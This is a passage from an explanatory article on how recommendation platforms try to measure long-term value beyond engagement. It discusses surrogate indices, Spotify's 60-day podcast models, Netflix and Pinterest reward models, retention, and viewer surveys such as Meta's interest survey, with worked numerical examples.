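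Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform that starts with no information about the values. It offers one item of each type for a fixed number of visits, then commits to whichever type the user chose more often. When few users benefited from niche items and the platform planned for the long term, users again gained a lot of value while engagement fell very little. Exploration should reduce engagement even less in a long feed. By the model's formula, replacing one of 35 popular items with a niche one lowers engagement by about 0.03 percent at that visit.

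The model is good evidence for reserving some space for risky items, but it doesn't cover late benefits. Its users know what each item is worth to them when they choose, so every item is in effect a search good. In the model, a fan picks the niche item almost as soon as it appears, but the future marine engineer may scroll past the interview, and the platform would conclude that she isn't interested.

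The gains also depend on repetition, because the model has an endless supply of niche items that fans value equally each time. Suppose instead that one fan in a hundred gets the 99 points only once and then returns to popular items. The trial is still worth running, but it adds only about half a point per user, which raises total value over 100 visits by about 0.25%.

The model also has only one niche type, whereas real platforms have thousands. Trying 200 niches one after another would take about 220 visits, and engagement would be lower throughout. Besbes and colleagues leave multiple niches to future research, along with users who tire of a type of content or have inconsistent preferences.

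### Videos that work by making people leave

Some videos succeed by getting people to stop watching. Suppose a video called "How to quit YouTube" gets a viewer to go to bed when she would otherwise have seen 30 more advertisements that evening. If YouTube earns a cent per advertisement, the video costs the company 30 cents. A recommender trained to lengthen sessions would learn to avoid it, even if nobody at YouTube wanted to keep her up.

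The same training would favour videos about quitting that don't help people quit. A pleasant video of someone tidying a desk, which ends by recommending another about tidying a wardrobe, can have nearly the same title as a video that does help, and can keep people watching for hours. If this argument is right, someone who searches YouTube for help with using it less will mostly find videos whose advice viewers don't follow.

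However, people seldom quit because of one video. They may hear the same message for a year or two, cut back, relapse and eventually stop. YouTube would have as much trouble tracing that decision to particular videos as it has tracing a career to them, so it couldn't easily demote them. It could trace the decision better by pooling each channel's videos or comparing similar viewers months later, but it would need the same methods to find videos with late benefits. Better measurement would help viewers only if YouTube were willing to recommend videos that lead people to use it less.

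YouTube might be willing, to some extent, to recommend a video that ends a viewer's session. It earns money from subscriptions as well as advertising, and a viewer who gets a quick answer and leaves satisfied may come back with her next question. A platform that ranked by retention could therefore recommend such a video. But subscriptions still give YouTube a reason to keep people watching if heavy users are less likely to cancel, and ranking by retention would still penalise a video whose viewers left for good. This reasoning about incentives doesn't establish how YouTube actually ranks such videos.

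Suppose a ten-minute video helps someone give up 20 minutes a day of watching that she regrets, and the change lasts a year. She gets back about 120 hours. By the definition of quality time used here, this may be one of the best videos she ever watches, though measured by watch time it is a loss of about 120 hours.

A platform can't correct this by rewarding videos that make people leave, because people also leave when a video is dull or the phone rings. To tell these cases apart, it would probably have to ask her weeks later whether she was glad she had stopped.

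## Predicting long-term value from early behaviour

Asking someone weeks later might work for one video, but a large platform tests thousands of changes a year and has to decide on most of them before their full effects appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities knew about this problem. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, while companies usually track long-term goals by the quarter or the year.

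When a long-term outcome would take too long to measure, experimenters use surrogates, which are earlier measurements that help predict it. A cancer trial, for example, may track tumour size because waiting to count deaths would take years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome, and when that prediction can be used in place of the outcome.

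### From past viewers to a new experiment

The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from the past and contains people's early behaviour and their later outcome. The second comes from a new experiment and contains who received the change and how they behaved early on, but their later outcome hasn't happened yet. The analyst uses the first set to work out the average outcome for people with each pattern of early behaviour:

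index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the later outcome, S the early measurements, and X whatever the platform knew about people beforehand, such as their age. The analyst then gives everyone in the experiment the index for their own early behaviour and compares the two groups:

estimated effect = average index with the change − average index without it

Suppose a video platform wants to predict what share of its viewers will say in six months that they are glad they use it. For each viewer's first week, it has recorded whether she visited on at least four days and whether she finished a long video.

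| First week | Past viewers who were glad after six months | Share of viewers, old ranking | Share of viewers, new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few visits, no long video | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Few visits, a long video | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Many visits, no long video | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Many visits, a long video | 60% | 20% | 30% |

Multiplying the first column by each of the others gives an index of 36 percent for the old ranking and 40 percent for the new one. So after a week, the platform can estimate that the new ranking will make another 4 percent of its viewers glad.

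This estimate is right only if three conditions hold. First, the platform must have assigned the new ranking at random, or at least in a way it can adjust for. Second, the link between early behaviour and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as it was in the past. Third, the new ranking must affect the outcome only through the early measurements. This condition, called surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. It means that once the analyst knows how a viewer behaved in her first week, knowing which ranking she had must not help predict whether she will be glad.

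Suppose the platform tests a streak counter, which shows how many days in a row a viewer has visited and resets to zero after a missed day. It gets a fifth of all viewers to visit every day, moving them from the first row of the table to the third. They don't watch anything they value more and are no more likely to be glad in six months, so the true effect is zero. The index still rises from 36 to 40 percent, as it did for the better ranking.

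Surrogacy has failed in the third row. Without the counter, 40 percent of the viewers in that row will be glad. With it, half the viewers in the row are there only out of habit, and 20 percent of those will be glad, which lowers the row's average to 30 percent. Past viewers visited often because they liked the platform, but the counter increased visits without making people like the platform more.

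Athey and colleagues give a similar example with advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy the product. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks that don't lead to purchases, so clicks alone overstate its effect on purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error, because clickbait does less to increase that time. More measurements usually make surrogacy more plausible, but Athey and colleagues prove that the two sets of data can't show whether the three conditions hold.

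The error can even reverse the sign of the predicted effect. If the counter also annoyed some viewers, the platform would predict a gain from a change that did harm, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a version in which short-term engagement rises overall while long-term retention falls.

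### How often early results mislead

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and predicted them from participants' employment, earnings and welfare records for the first six quarters, using the relationship between early records and long-term results in three other locations. The predicted effect on employment was close to the one researchers had measured over nine years. Its standard error was 35 percent smaller than that of the measured effect, because the prediction leaves out variation in later employment that the first six quarters don't predict, such as job losses from a factory closing in year seven.

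Unlike a training course, which ends, a new ranking still determines which videos viewers see in month six, so its effects in that month can't all have passed through what viewers did in week one. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change breaks the surrogacy condition in this way. They also warn that the narrow error margins of a surrogate index don't account for hidden bias, so a precise estimate may still be wrong.

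Even so, early results are usually a fair guide to later ones. The experts at the workshop agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, and that it is often hard to beat the simplest surrogate, which is the early value of the outcome itself, such as using this week's visits to predict visits in six months. In one Netflix analysis they cite, launch decisions after two weeks matched those after two months in 95 percent of 200 A/B tests.

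That figure overstates how well the method works, because most tests have no clear winner at either date. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports two stricter measures. It found that 79 percent of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index also won after two months, and that the index identified 65 percent of all the changes that won after two months. If a tenth of all tests have a winner, these rates imply agreement in about 95 percent of tests, even though the platform would miss about a third of its successes. Two months is also short compared with the time it takes to form a habit or build a career.

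The simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, doesn't always work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), decisions based on customers' revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. But a surrogate index gave estimates after the first month that the researchers couldn't distinguish from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues add that early values are a poor guide when the outcome is rare or happens only once, which is true of many of the most valuable outcomes of watching a video.

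Sign changes are also more common for the changes that matter most here, those that alter how much a ranking relies on signals of quality. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases:

- Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4 percent more posts than other users. After two years it was less active overall.
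- Facebook cut notifications to the ones most relevant to each user. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.
- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People typed more queries to finish the same task, but gradually came back less often.
- YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which raised watch time in the end, had lowered it by 0.5 percent after three weeks.

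A team that judged these four changes by early engagement would have made the wrong decision each time.

### Learning from past experiments

Much of the difficulty in predicting long-term value comes from the historical data. People who use a platform heavily this week tend to use it heavily in six months, partly because they have a lot of free time. A new ranking can't give people more free time, so even if it raises use this week, it may not raise use in six months. When researchers compared estimates from ordinary user data with the results of a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, they found that the estimates were often biased and some had the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for cases where an unmeasured factor, such as free time, affects both early behaviour and the later outcome.

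A platform can avoid the problem by checking, across a set of long past experiments, whether the changes that raised an early measurement also raised the later outcome. Random assignment balances users' free time across groups on average, but chance differences remain. If one group happens to contain a few more enthusiasts, both its early and its later figures will be high, and the two will seem linked even when the change did nothing. One remedy is to split the users in each test at random into two halves, then compare the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other. Both halves reflect the true effect of the change, but the chance differences in one are unrelated to those in the other.

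Few companies have enough long experiments for this, and results from one kind of change may not apply to another. A participant in the workshop described how a team could make a good surrogate unreliable by optimizing for it. Past tests might show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team trying to raise day-7 activity could then send everyone a notification every seven days.

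### Sixty days of listening

Spotify has built a late outcome into its recommendations. For podcasts, it counts the days on which someone listens to a show during the 60 days after discovering it. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) introduced what Spotify calls stickiness models, which predict how strong a listener's habit with a particular show will become. The ranking then multiplies two predictions:

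score = P(discovers the show if shown it) × expected active days over 60 days

If a listener has a 10 percent chance of trying a crime podcast and would then listen on three days, the show scores 0.3. A history podcast that the listener has a 6 percent chance of trying and would play on eight days scores 0.48. An older version of the system ranked shows only by the chance of discovery, so it would have put the crime podcast first.

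A show released last week has no 60-day results. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) starts with an estimate based on how earlier shows performed and revises it as each day's listening comes in. Suppose similar shows average six active days, with a standard deviation of two. After a week, the behaviour of the new show's first listeners suggests ten days, also with a standard deviation of two. The two figures get equal weight, so the estimate is eight. If the listeners' behaviour still suggests ten a few weeks later and the standard deviation has fallen to one, that figure gets four fifths of the weight and the estimate rises to 9.2.

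Zhang and colleagues first compared several methods in simulations using real listening records for 200 shows. One method rated each show by whether people came back to it the day after discovering it. It kept choosing worse shows than it could have and never caught up. Another waited for the full results and did about as badly until day 60. The method that used each day's listening as it arrived did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had every outcome immediately.

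In a second simulation, 60 shows were available at any time, and each day a new one replaced the oldest. A show therefore left at about the time its full results came in, and waiting for them was no better than relying on the second day. The daily method's losses were less than half those of either alternative, but it lost most of its advantage when the researchers removed what it had learned from earlier shows. The method depends on new podcasts gaining and losing listeners in much the same way as old ones.

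Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users, on a home-page shelf of podcasts that were new to each listener. The comparison group's ranking was already optimised for 60-day listening, but it had to wait the full 60 days for results. Zhang and colleagues report substantial improvements, and Spotify later used the method for its podcast recommendations worldwide.

Unlike with a surrogate index, Spotify eventually sees the 60-day outcome for every show, so it can correct its estimate if early behaviour was misleading. But the outcome is still a form of engagement. A podcast that someone falls asleep to on 30 nights gets 30 times as many active days as a single episode that settles their choice of career.

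### Rewards for what happens next

Netflix and Pinterest reward early behaviour that tends to come before continued use. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Netflix ranker built on a language model, which reads a member's viewing history as text and scores the whole catalogue. During training, separate reward models give each past choice a weight. A choice gets more weight if similar choices have tended to come before members returned, explored more of the catalogue or stayed engaged over time. Other rewards serve business aims, such as balancing films against games and podcasts.

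If a series had a weight of 2 and a film had a weight of 0.5, training would penalise the ranker four times as heavily for a mistake about the series. The weights come from correlations in historical data, so they can be wrong in the same way as the index was with the streak counter. For example, a series may get a high weight because people with empty evenings watch it.

Netflix tested GenRec for four weeks on about 10 percent of its traffic. The company's core metric rose by 0.006 percent relative to the existing ranker. Li and colleagues consider this meaningful at Netflix's scale, especially as GenRec needed about a fortieth as many labelled examples in its final stage of training. But the test compared two complete rankers, so we can't tell from it whether the rewards contributed to the increase.

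Pinterest has explained in more detail which signals it chose and why. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict this switch from what people did on a single day. It scored a person who switched above one who didn't 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

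Some signals changed direction depending on how the researchers counted them. For example, clicking more than usual for that user in a day predicted regular use, but clicking more than usual per image seen predicted less regular use. Saving images and exploring from one to the next predicted regular use by both measures.

Pinterest built three kinds of reward from these results. The first adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, with later ones counting for less. The second penalizes images that people open and abandon almost at once. The third gives extra weight to images that users engage with outside their established interests. The company tested the rewards on its home feed, mostly for three to four weeks with 1.5 percent of traffic.

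| Reward | Successful sessions | Time spent | Other reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions (downloads and screenshots) | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Penalty for brief openings | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Share of weekly users with two or more interests +0.18% |

The figures for the penalty come from its second version. The first version penalised any opening shorter than one second, and the overall results for the home feed looked good enough that a team relying on them alone would have launched it. Longer measurement showed that less active users, whom the team most wanted to keep, were engaging less and returning less often. Wang and colleagues found that a threshold of half a second worked better for these users and removed the harm.

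The bar for a "successful" session is low, since the user only has to do one thing from a list that includes searching, saving and opening an image. Wang and colleagues also argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to faster returns and so to retention. People whose session lasted more than five minutes came back a median of 2.2 hours sooner than the rest. But as the researchers acknowledge, this evidence is observational, and someone with a free afternoon will both stay longer and return sooner.

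### Satisfaction in twenty steps

Labels can be even more seriously misleading. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) present LERL, a system in which a language model picks categories of content and a second program picks items within them. The second program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Xia and colleagues report that LERL significantly improves long-term user satisfaction.

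The experiments ran entirely in a simulator built from two sets of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. The researchers measured satisfaction by how many rounds of recommendations a simulated user stayed for, up to 20, and by the total reward from predicted clicks. The simulator can also model people returning for later sessions, but these experiments covered one session at a time, so "long-term" here means up to the twentieth round.

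The table compares LERL with the system that earned the most per round on each set of records.

| Records | System | Rounds | Reward per round | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | LERL | 16.4 | 0.64 | 10.5 |
| KuaiRec | TD3 | 11.0 | 0.80 | 8.8 |
| KuaiRand | LERL | 17.2 | 0.72 | 12.3 |
| KuaiRand | DNaIR | 13.5 | 0.72 | 9.8 |

On KuaiRec, LERL's users got a fifth less from each round than TD3's but stayed for about 50% more rounds, so their total was higher. On KuaiRand, LERL's whole advantage came from longer sessions. The researchers had programmed the simulated users to leave sooner when consecutive lists repeated a category, and LERL's language model is meant to avoid such repetition. The results are good evidence that LERL can lengthen sessions under that rule. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive viewers, longer sessions could mean that a visit was worth more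 to them or much less.

### When people come back

If staying is ambiguous, coming back may be a better sign of value. Agarwal, Usunier, Lazaric and Nickel proposed using it in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). The title refers to a common distinction in psychology between fast, impulsive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In their model, everything a person watches makes her more likely to return for a while. The part of this effect that comes from instant gratification fades quickly, and the part that comes from real usefulness lasts. In simplified form:

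rate of return = usual rate + Σ (usefulness × slow decay + gratification × fast decay)

with the sum running over everything she has watched.

Suppose a quarrel initially adds 0.8 visits a day to a user's rate of return, and the effect halves every six hours. A good lecture initially adds only 0.2, but its effect halves every seven days. The quarrel has the larger effect for about the first 12 hours. After 24 hours, it adds 0.05 visits a day and the lecture adds 0.18. In total, the quarrel brings about 0.3 extra visits and the lecture about 2. A platform that counted minutes or next-hour returns would favour the quarrel, while one that fitted both decay curves could tell them apart.

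Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on return times can separate the two effects if people behave as the model says, and they demonstrate this with synthetic data. The separation depends entirely on how quickly each effect fades, so the model has to assume that nothing impulsive has a lasting effect. But habits do have lasting effects. The people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut back on their apps were still using them less weeks after the payments stopped. A streak counter that built a habit lasting that long would produce return times like those produced by a series of excellent lectures.

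Useful videos can also look like impulsive choices, because they don't always bring viewers back. A traffic report can be very useful this morning without giving anyone a reason to return next week. Someone who has repaired a washing machine may have no reason to return until another appliance breaks. The model also makes Pinterest's finding harder to interpret, since returning two hours sooner fits gratification at least as well as usefulness.

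### Retention as a stand-in for value

Retention captures some of what engagement misses. People can be drawn into a video they regret, but the next day they can decide again whether to open the app, and Facebook's clickbait test suggests that many eventually decide not to. This effect takes time to appear. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If it grows steadily towards that size, a one-week test detects about 15 percent of it, and a three-month test nearly 90 percent.

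But waiting doesn't remove the effect of habit. Pinterest once tested badges, the small markers that show there is new content. Daily users rose by 7 percent, and in an experiment that ran for over a year the gain shrank to 2.5 percent but never disappeared. The badges may have reminded people of something they enjoy, or they may have trained them to check. Retention would rise in either case, and also if viewers kept overestimating the value of their next visit.

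People also return to an app because they lack a better alternative. A teenager whose friends arrange their weekends on one app will open it every day, whatever she thinks of its feed. This can't create a false difference in an A/B test, because random assignment gives both groups similar alternatives on average. But it hides real differences, because she comes back whether a change makes her evenings better or worse, so the test records no effect on her.

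Retention therefore measures the opinion of people who are close to leaving or joining. Suppose 900 people each gain 10 points a week from a platform, compared with what they would otherwise do. Another 100 would lose half a point, so they stay away. A new ranking makes the platform worth one point more to the 100 and two points less to the 900. All 1,000 now use it, so the number of users has risen by 11 percent, but the total value has fallen from 9,000 points to 7,250. A longer experiment wouldn't reveal the loss, because the 900 are still better off staying than leaving.

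## Asking viewers what was worth their time

Retention figures don't show the 900 viewers who each lost two points a week and stayed, but a platform could find out about them by asking. An item-level survey asks a user about one particular video or post. Platforms use the answers to compare groups in A/B tests and to train models that predict what users would have said about videos they weren't asked about. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

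To rank videos using survey answers, a platform samples some viewings, asks viewers about them, corrects for who answers, trains a model on the answers and predicts an answer for every other viewing. Its choices at each step can change which videos rank highest.

### A hundred answers per million viewings

Survey questions interrupt viewers, so platforms ask them rarely. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that researchers at Kuaishou ran in a short-video app. The app asks about roughly 0.5 percent of viewings, and viewers answer fewer than 2 percent of the questions, so a million viewings produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) also reports a response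 rate of roughly 2 percent, measured at Google. That is higher than the 0.75 percent average that *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives for online surveys, but lower than the 4.4 percent it gives for surveys by mail.

The Kuaishou survey appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so that people have seen enough to judge. But people who swipe away after three seconds never get the survey, and they are often the ones who liked the video least. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta surveyed people at random, whether they had watched a video, engaged with it or skipped it, so some of them had hardly seen the video they were judging.

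Sampling viewings at random also differs from sampling viewers. Someone who watches 90 videos a week is nine times as likely to get a question as someone who watches 10. That suits a platform that wants to know about its typical viewing, but the results may not reflect the typical viewer's opinion.

### What to ask

Suppose the viewer from the first example has now seen both videos and repaired her washing machine. She might answer five common kinds of question like this:

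| Question | Repair guide | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Does this video match your interests? | Not at all | A lot |
| Are you satisfied with this video? | Yes | Yes |
| Was this video worth your time? | Completely | Barely |
| Will you come back for more like this? | Unlikely | Likely |
| Do you regret watching it? | No | Yes |

She has no interest in washing machines and hopes she'll never need another guide, so the quarrel ranks higher on two of the questions. The two videos tie on satisfaction, because the quarrel was as entertaining as its title promised. The guide ranks higher only on the questions about worth and regret. Her answers are invented, and other viewers would answer differently, but a platform that treats these questions as interchangeable could easily promote the wrong video.

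Asking whether a video was worth someone's time comes closest to the working definition of quality time, though viewers have to think of the alternatives themselves. The test is also easy to pass. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" doesn't separate videos that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, as in one survey whose options were "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

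Small changes in wording can also change what a question measures. Several participants had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Survey researchers often use the second form because people answer more candidly about others than about themselves, but the platform then learns less about whether the viewer spent her own time well.

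A company can also choose a survey question because it expects certain answers. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The resulting changes may still be good. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. But if a company picks a question because the answers support a demotion it already wanted, those answers are poor evidence that users wanted the demotion too.

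A question about regret has the opposite fault from "worth your time", because it suggests that something went wrong. A more balanced question would be, "Would you still spend those 20 minutes on this video, or would you rather have done something else?" This mentions the alternative, as the working definition requires. It is rather long for a strip at the bottom of a phone screen, so a platform would have to test whether people read all of it.

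### When to ask

If the platform asks immediately, the viewer knows which video the question is about and how she felt about it. That is enough to judge a comedy, but it is too early to judge the repair guide because she hasn't tried the repair yet. The Kuaishou survey can even appear while the video is still playing, before the viewer has seen the ending, which strongly affects how people remember an experience.

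Asking about a whole session can reveal a problem that asking about single videos misses. Someone may find each of 40 clips mildly worthwhile and still think that watching them for two hours was a waste. Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins, which gives people time to reflect. But this misses viewers who don't come back, including those who were unhappy enough to delete the app. An answer about the whole session also doesn't show which clips made it feel like a waste.

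Broader questions also need more answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for a test to detect reliably. By the earlier sample-size approximation, detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations takes 16/0.05² = 6,400 answers per group. At a 2 percent response rate, the platform would have to ask 320,000 people per group.

Finding out whether the washing machine still runs requires asking the viewer weeks later, but by then she may have forgotten the video or may credit it with something a friend taught her. Researchers know little about how such judgements develop. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for research, whose developers regularly survey its long-term readers. They found little or no published work on how people's experience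 of a recommender changes over time, or on how long a change to the recommender takes to have an effect.

A platform can combine the two by asking many people right away and asking a few of them again after three weeks. The early answer then serves as a surrogate for the late one. Suppose that 70 percent of people who call a repair guide completely worth their time are still glad of it three weeks later, but only 20 percent of people who say the same about a quarrel are. The platform should then give the early answer less weight for quarrels than for repair guides.

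### Correcting for who answers

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform asks 500 heavy users and 500 light users whether they are satisfied.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 500 | 500 |
| Answered | 50 (10%) | 10 (2%) |
| Satisfied, among those who answered | 40 (80%) | 4 (40%) |
| People each answer stands for | 10 | 50 |

Of the 60 people who answered, 44 are satisfied, or 73 percent. But five sixths of the answers come from heavy users, who make up only half of the people asked. To correct for this, the platform divides each answer by the chance that such a person would respond. An answer from a heavy user counts 1/0.10 = 10 times, and one from a light user 1/0.02 = 50 times:

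(40 × 10 + 4 × 50) / (50 × 10 + 10 × 50) = 600/1,000 = 60 percent

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. It makes the estimate less stable because ten light users now supply half of the total. If one of them changed their answer, the result would move by five points. The margin of error is about 16 points either way.

The platform also has to decide whether the figure should describe people or viewings. The estimate for people is 60 percent. If heavy users watch nine times as many videos as light users, and these rates hold for each viewing, the estimate for viewings is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent, which is higher than the uncorrected figure.

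The correction fails if satisfaction affects who answers within each group. Suppose satisfied light users are three times as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones. The same ten answers would then imply that about 18 percent of light users are satisfied, not 40 percent, and the overall figure would be 49 percent. The platform couldn't detect this from the survey, because it doesn't know whether the people who didn't respond were satisfied.

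Some evidence suggests that people who don't leave a rating are often dissatisfied. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) reports a study of a customer chat service in which researchers trained a model to infer ratings from conversations. The model classified most of the customers who hadn't left a rating as probably dissatisfied, unlike those who had.

Christakopoulou and colleagues found the same tendency in a large, unnamed recommender at Google, where response rates rose with satisfaction scores. They built one model to predict both how a user would rate an item and whether the user would respond. During training, they weighted each rating by the inverse of the predicted chance of a response. Users who very rarely respond would have received enormous weights, so the researchers capped the weights, accepting some bias in return for a steadier estimate. In the example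 above, a cap of 30 would give 65 percent, between the raw and the fully corrected figures.

The researchers then tested the corrected model on live traffic. Unsatisfying engagement fell overall, with the largest drop in the groups that answered the fewest surveys and a slight rise in the group that answered the most. One would hope for this result if the old model had favored people who like surveys over everyone else. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers measured dissatisfaction among people who seldom answer.

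TikTok uses a similar correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys, one asking whether people liked a recent video and the other whether a video is suitable for the platform. The number of surveys someone has submitted before is among the most useful predictors of whether they will respond. In A/B tests, the corrected model lowered the share of answers calling videos inappropriate by 3.5 percent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may tap an answer at random, which weighting can't correct. If a fifth of respondents do so, a real ten-point difference between two videos shrinks to eight.

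An A/B test doesn't remove the problem either. The platform assigns the rankings at random, but people still choose whether to respond, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. Suppose a new ranking leaves everyone in the example exactly as satisfied as before but makes light users twice as willing to answer. The uncorrected satisfaction rate drops from 73 to 69 percent, and the team may abandon a harmless change.

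### Predicting the missing answers

The platform then trains a model on the weighted answers to predict a viewer's answer from data about the viewer, the video and the occasion. In 2019, YouTube's engineers described a neural network that predicts survey responses alongside engagement and explained how the ranking uses both predictions.

These predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If half of all viewings are satisfying and a model splits viewings into the half it rates higher and the half it rates lower, a correlation of 0.2 means that people were satisfied with 60 percent of the higher half and 40 percent of the lower half. That is too weak to judge a single video, but it can still improve a feed that makes millions of such choices. Several platforms also found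 that a model could predict well for videos about cats and badly for videos about politics, so the platforms might need to collect more answers about particular subjects.

Rough predictions are a particular problem for a measure like YouTube's "valued watchtime", which counts minutes of highly rated viewing. Suppose a 40-minute video of a quarrel has a 30 percent chance of getting four or five stars from a viewer, and a ten-minute repair guide has a 90 percent chance. If a platform multiplies each video's length by its chance of a high rating, the quarrel is worth 12 valued minutes and the guide nine. The quarrel ranks higher because it is longer, even though the viewer probably won't rate it highly.

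Survey answers can also get lost in training, because a single model that learns from billions of clicks and a few thousand survey answers will fit almost entirely to the clicks. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou therefore gave the survey its own small set of parameters, which the main model can use but its training on clicks can't overwrite. They also trained the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. In a seven-day test on two parts of the app, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

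The Kuaishou researchers checked that their survey measured something real by showing that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying. Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta argued almost the reverse, that their survey was valuable because its answers had little in common with engagement. Both arguments have some merit, because answers unrelated to anything people do might be noise, and a survey that matched engagement perfectly would add no information to the logs.

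### Meta's survey of interests

In January 2026, Meta published an account of its User True Interest Survey model, which it uses to rank Facebook Reels. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks people a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse.

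It then reduces each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it. The model's inputs are the predictions that the main ranking system already makes, such as the chance of a like, and some new features describing the user's behaviour and the video. This design is efficient because the main system has already learned a great deal from engagement, so the small model only has to learn how those predictions relate to viewers' answers.

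Meta compared the model with its previous rule of thumb for identifying people's interests. Precision is the share of videos flagged as matches that users confirmed, and recall is the share of true matches that the system flagged.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The percentages in either column imply that about 39 percent of the videos in the comparison were matches. A system that always answered "no match" would therefore have been right 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule would flag about 369 and be wrong about 191 of them. The survey model would flag about 411 and be wrong about 151. The survey model is clearly better, but viewers still say that more than a third of the videos it flags don't match their interests.

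Meta feeds the prediction into the final value formula, where it gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Meta also uses the predictions to rebuild its profile of each user's interests, which affects which videos are retrieved. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34 percent. Meta says people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, and that retention improved.

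Meta reported these results itself and gave no figure for retention and no length for the tests. The rise in ratings is the least surprising result, since Meta trained the model to predict those ratings. More importantly, Meta asked viewers how well videos matched their interests, not whether the videos were worth their time. If the man who is trying to stop gambling answered honestly, he would have to say that poker streams match his interests very well, and a system that learned from his answer would show him more of them. Meta describes the model's output as the probability that a user is "satisfied" with a video, although it didn't ask viewers whether they were satisfied.

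### Meta's question about coming back

Bakhshi and colleagues wanted a question that would predict whether people return. They asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this", and compared the answers with those from separate surveys about interests and whether a video was worth the viewer's time. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries, roughly 59,000 to 76,000 for each question.

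The researchers first trained a model on people's past and current behaviour to predict whether they would watch videos on the platform the next day. Then they added the answers from one survey at a time to the model.

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
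| Plus match to interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

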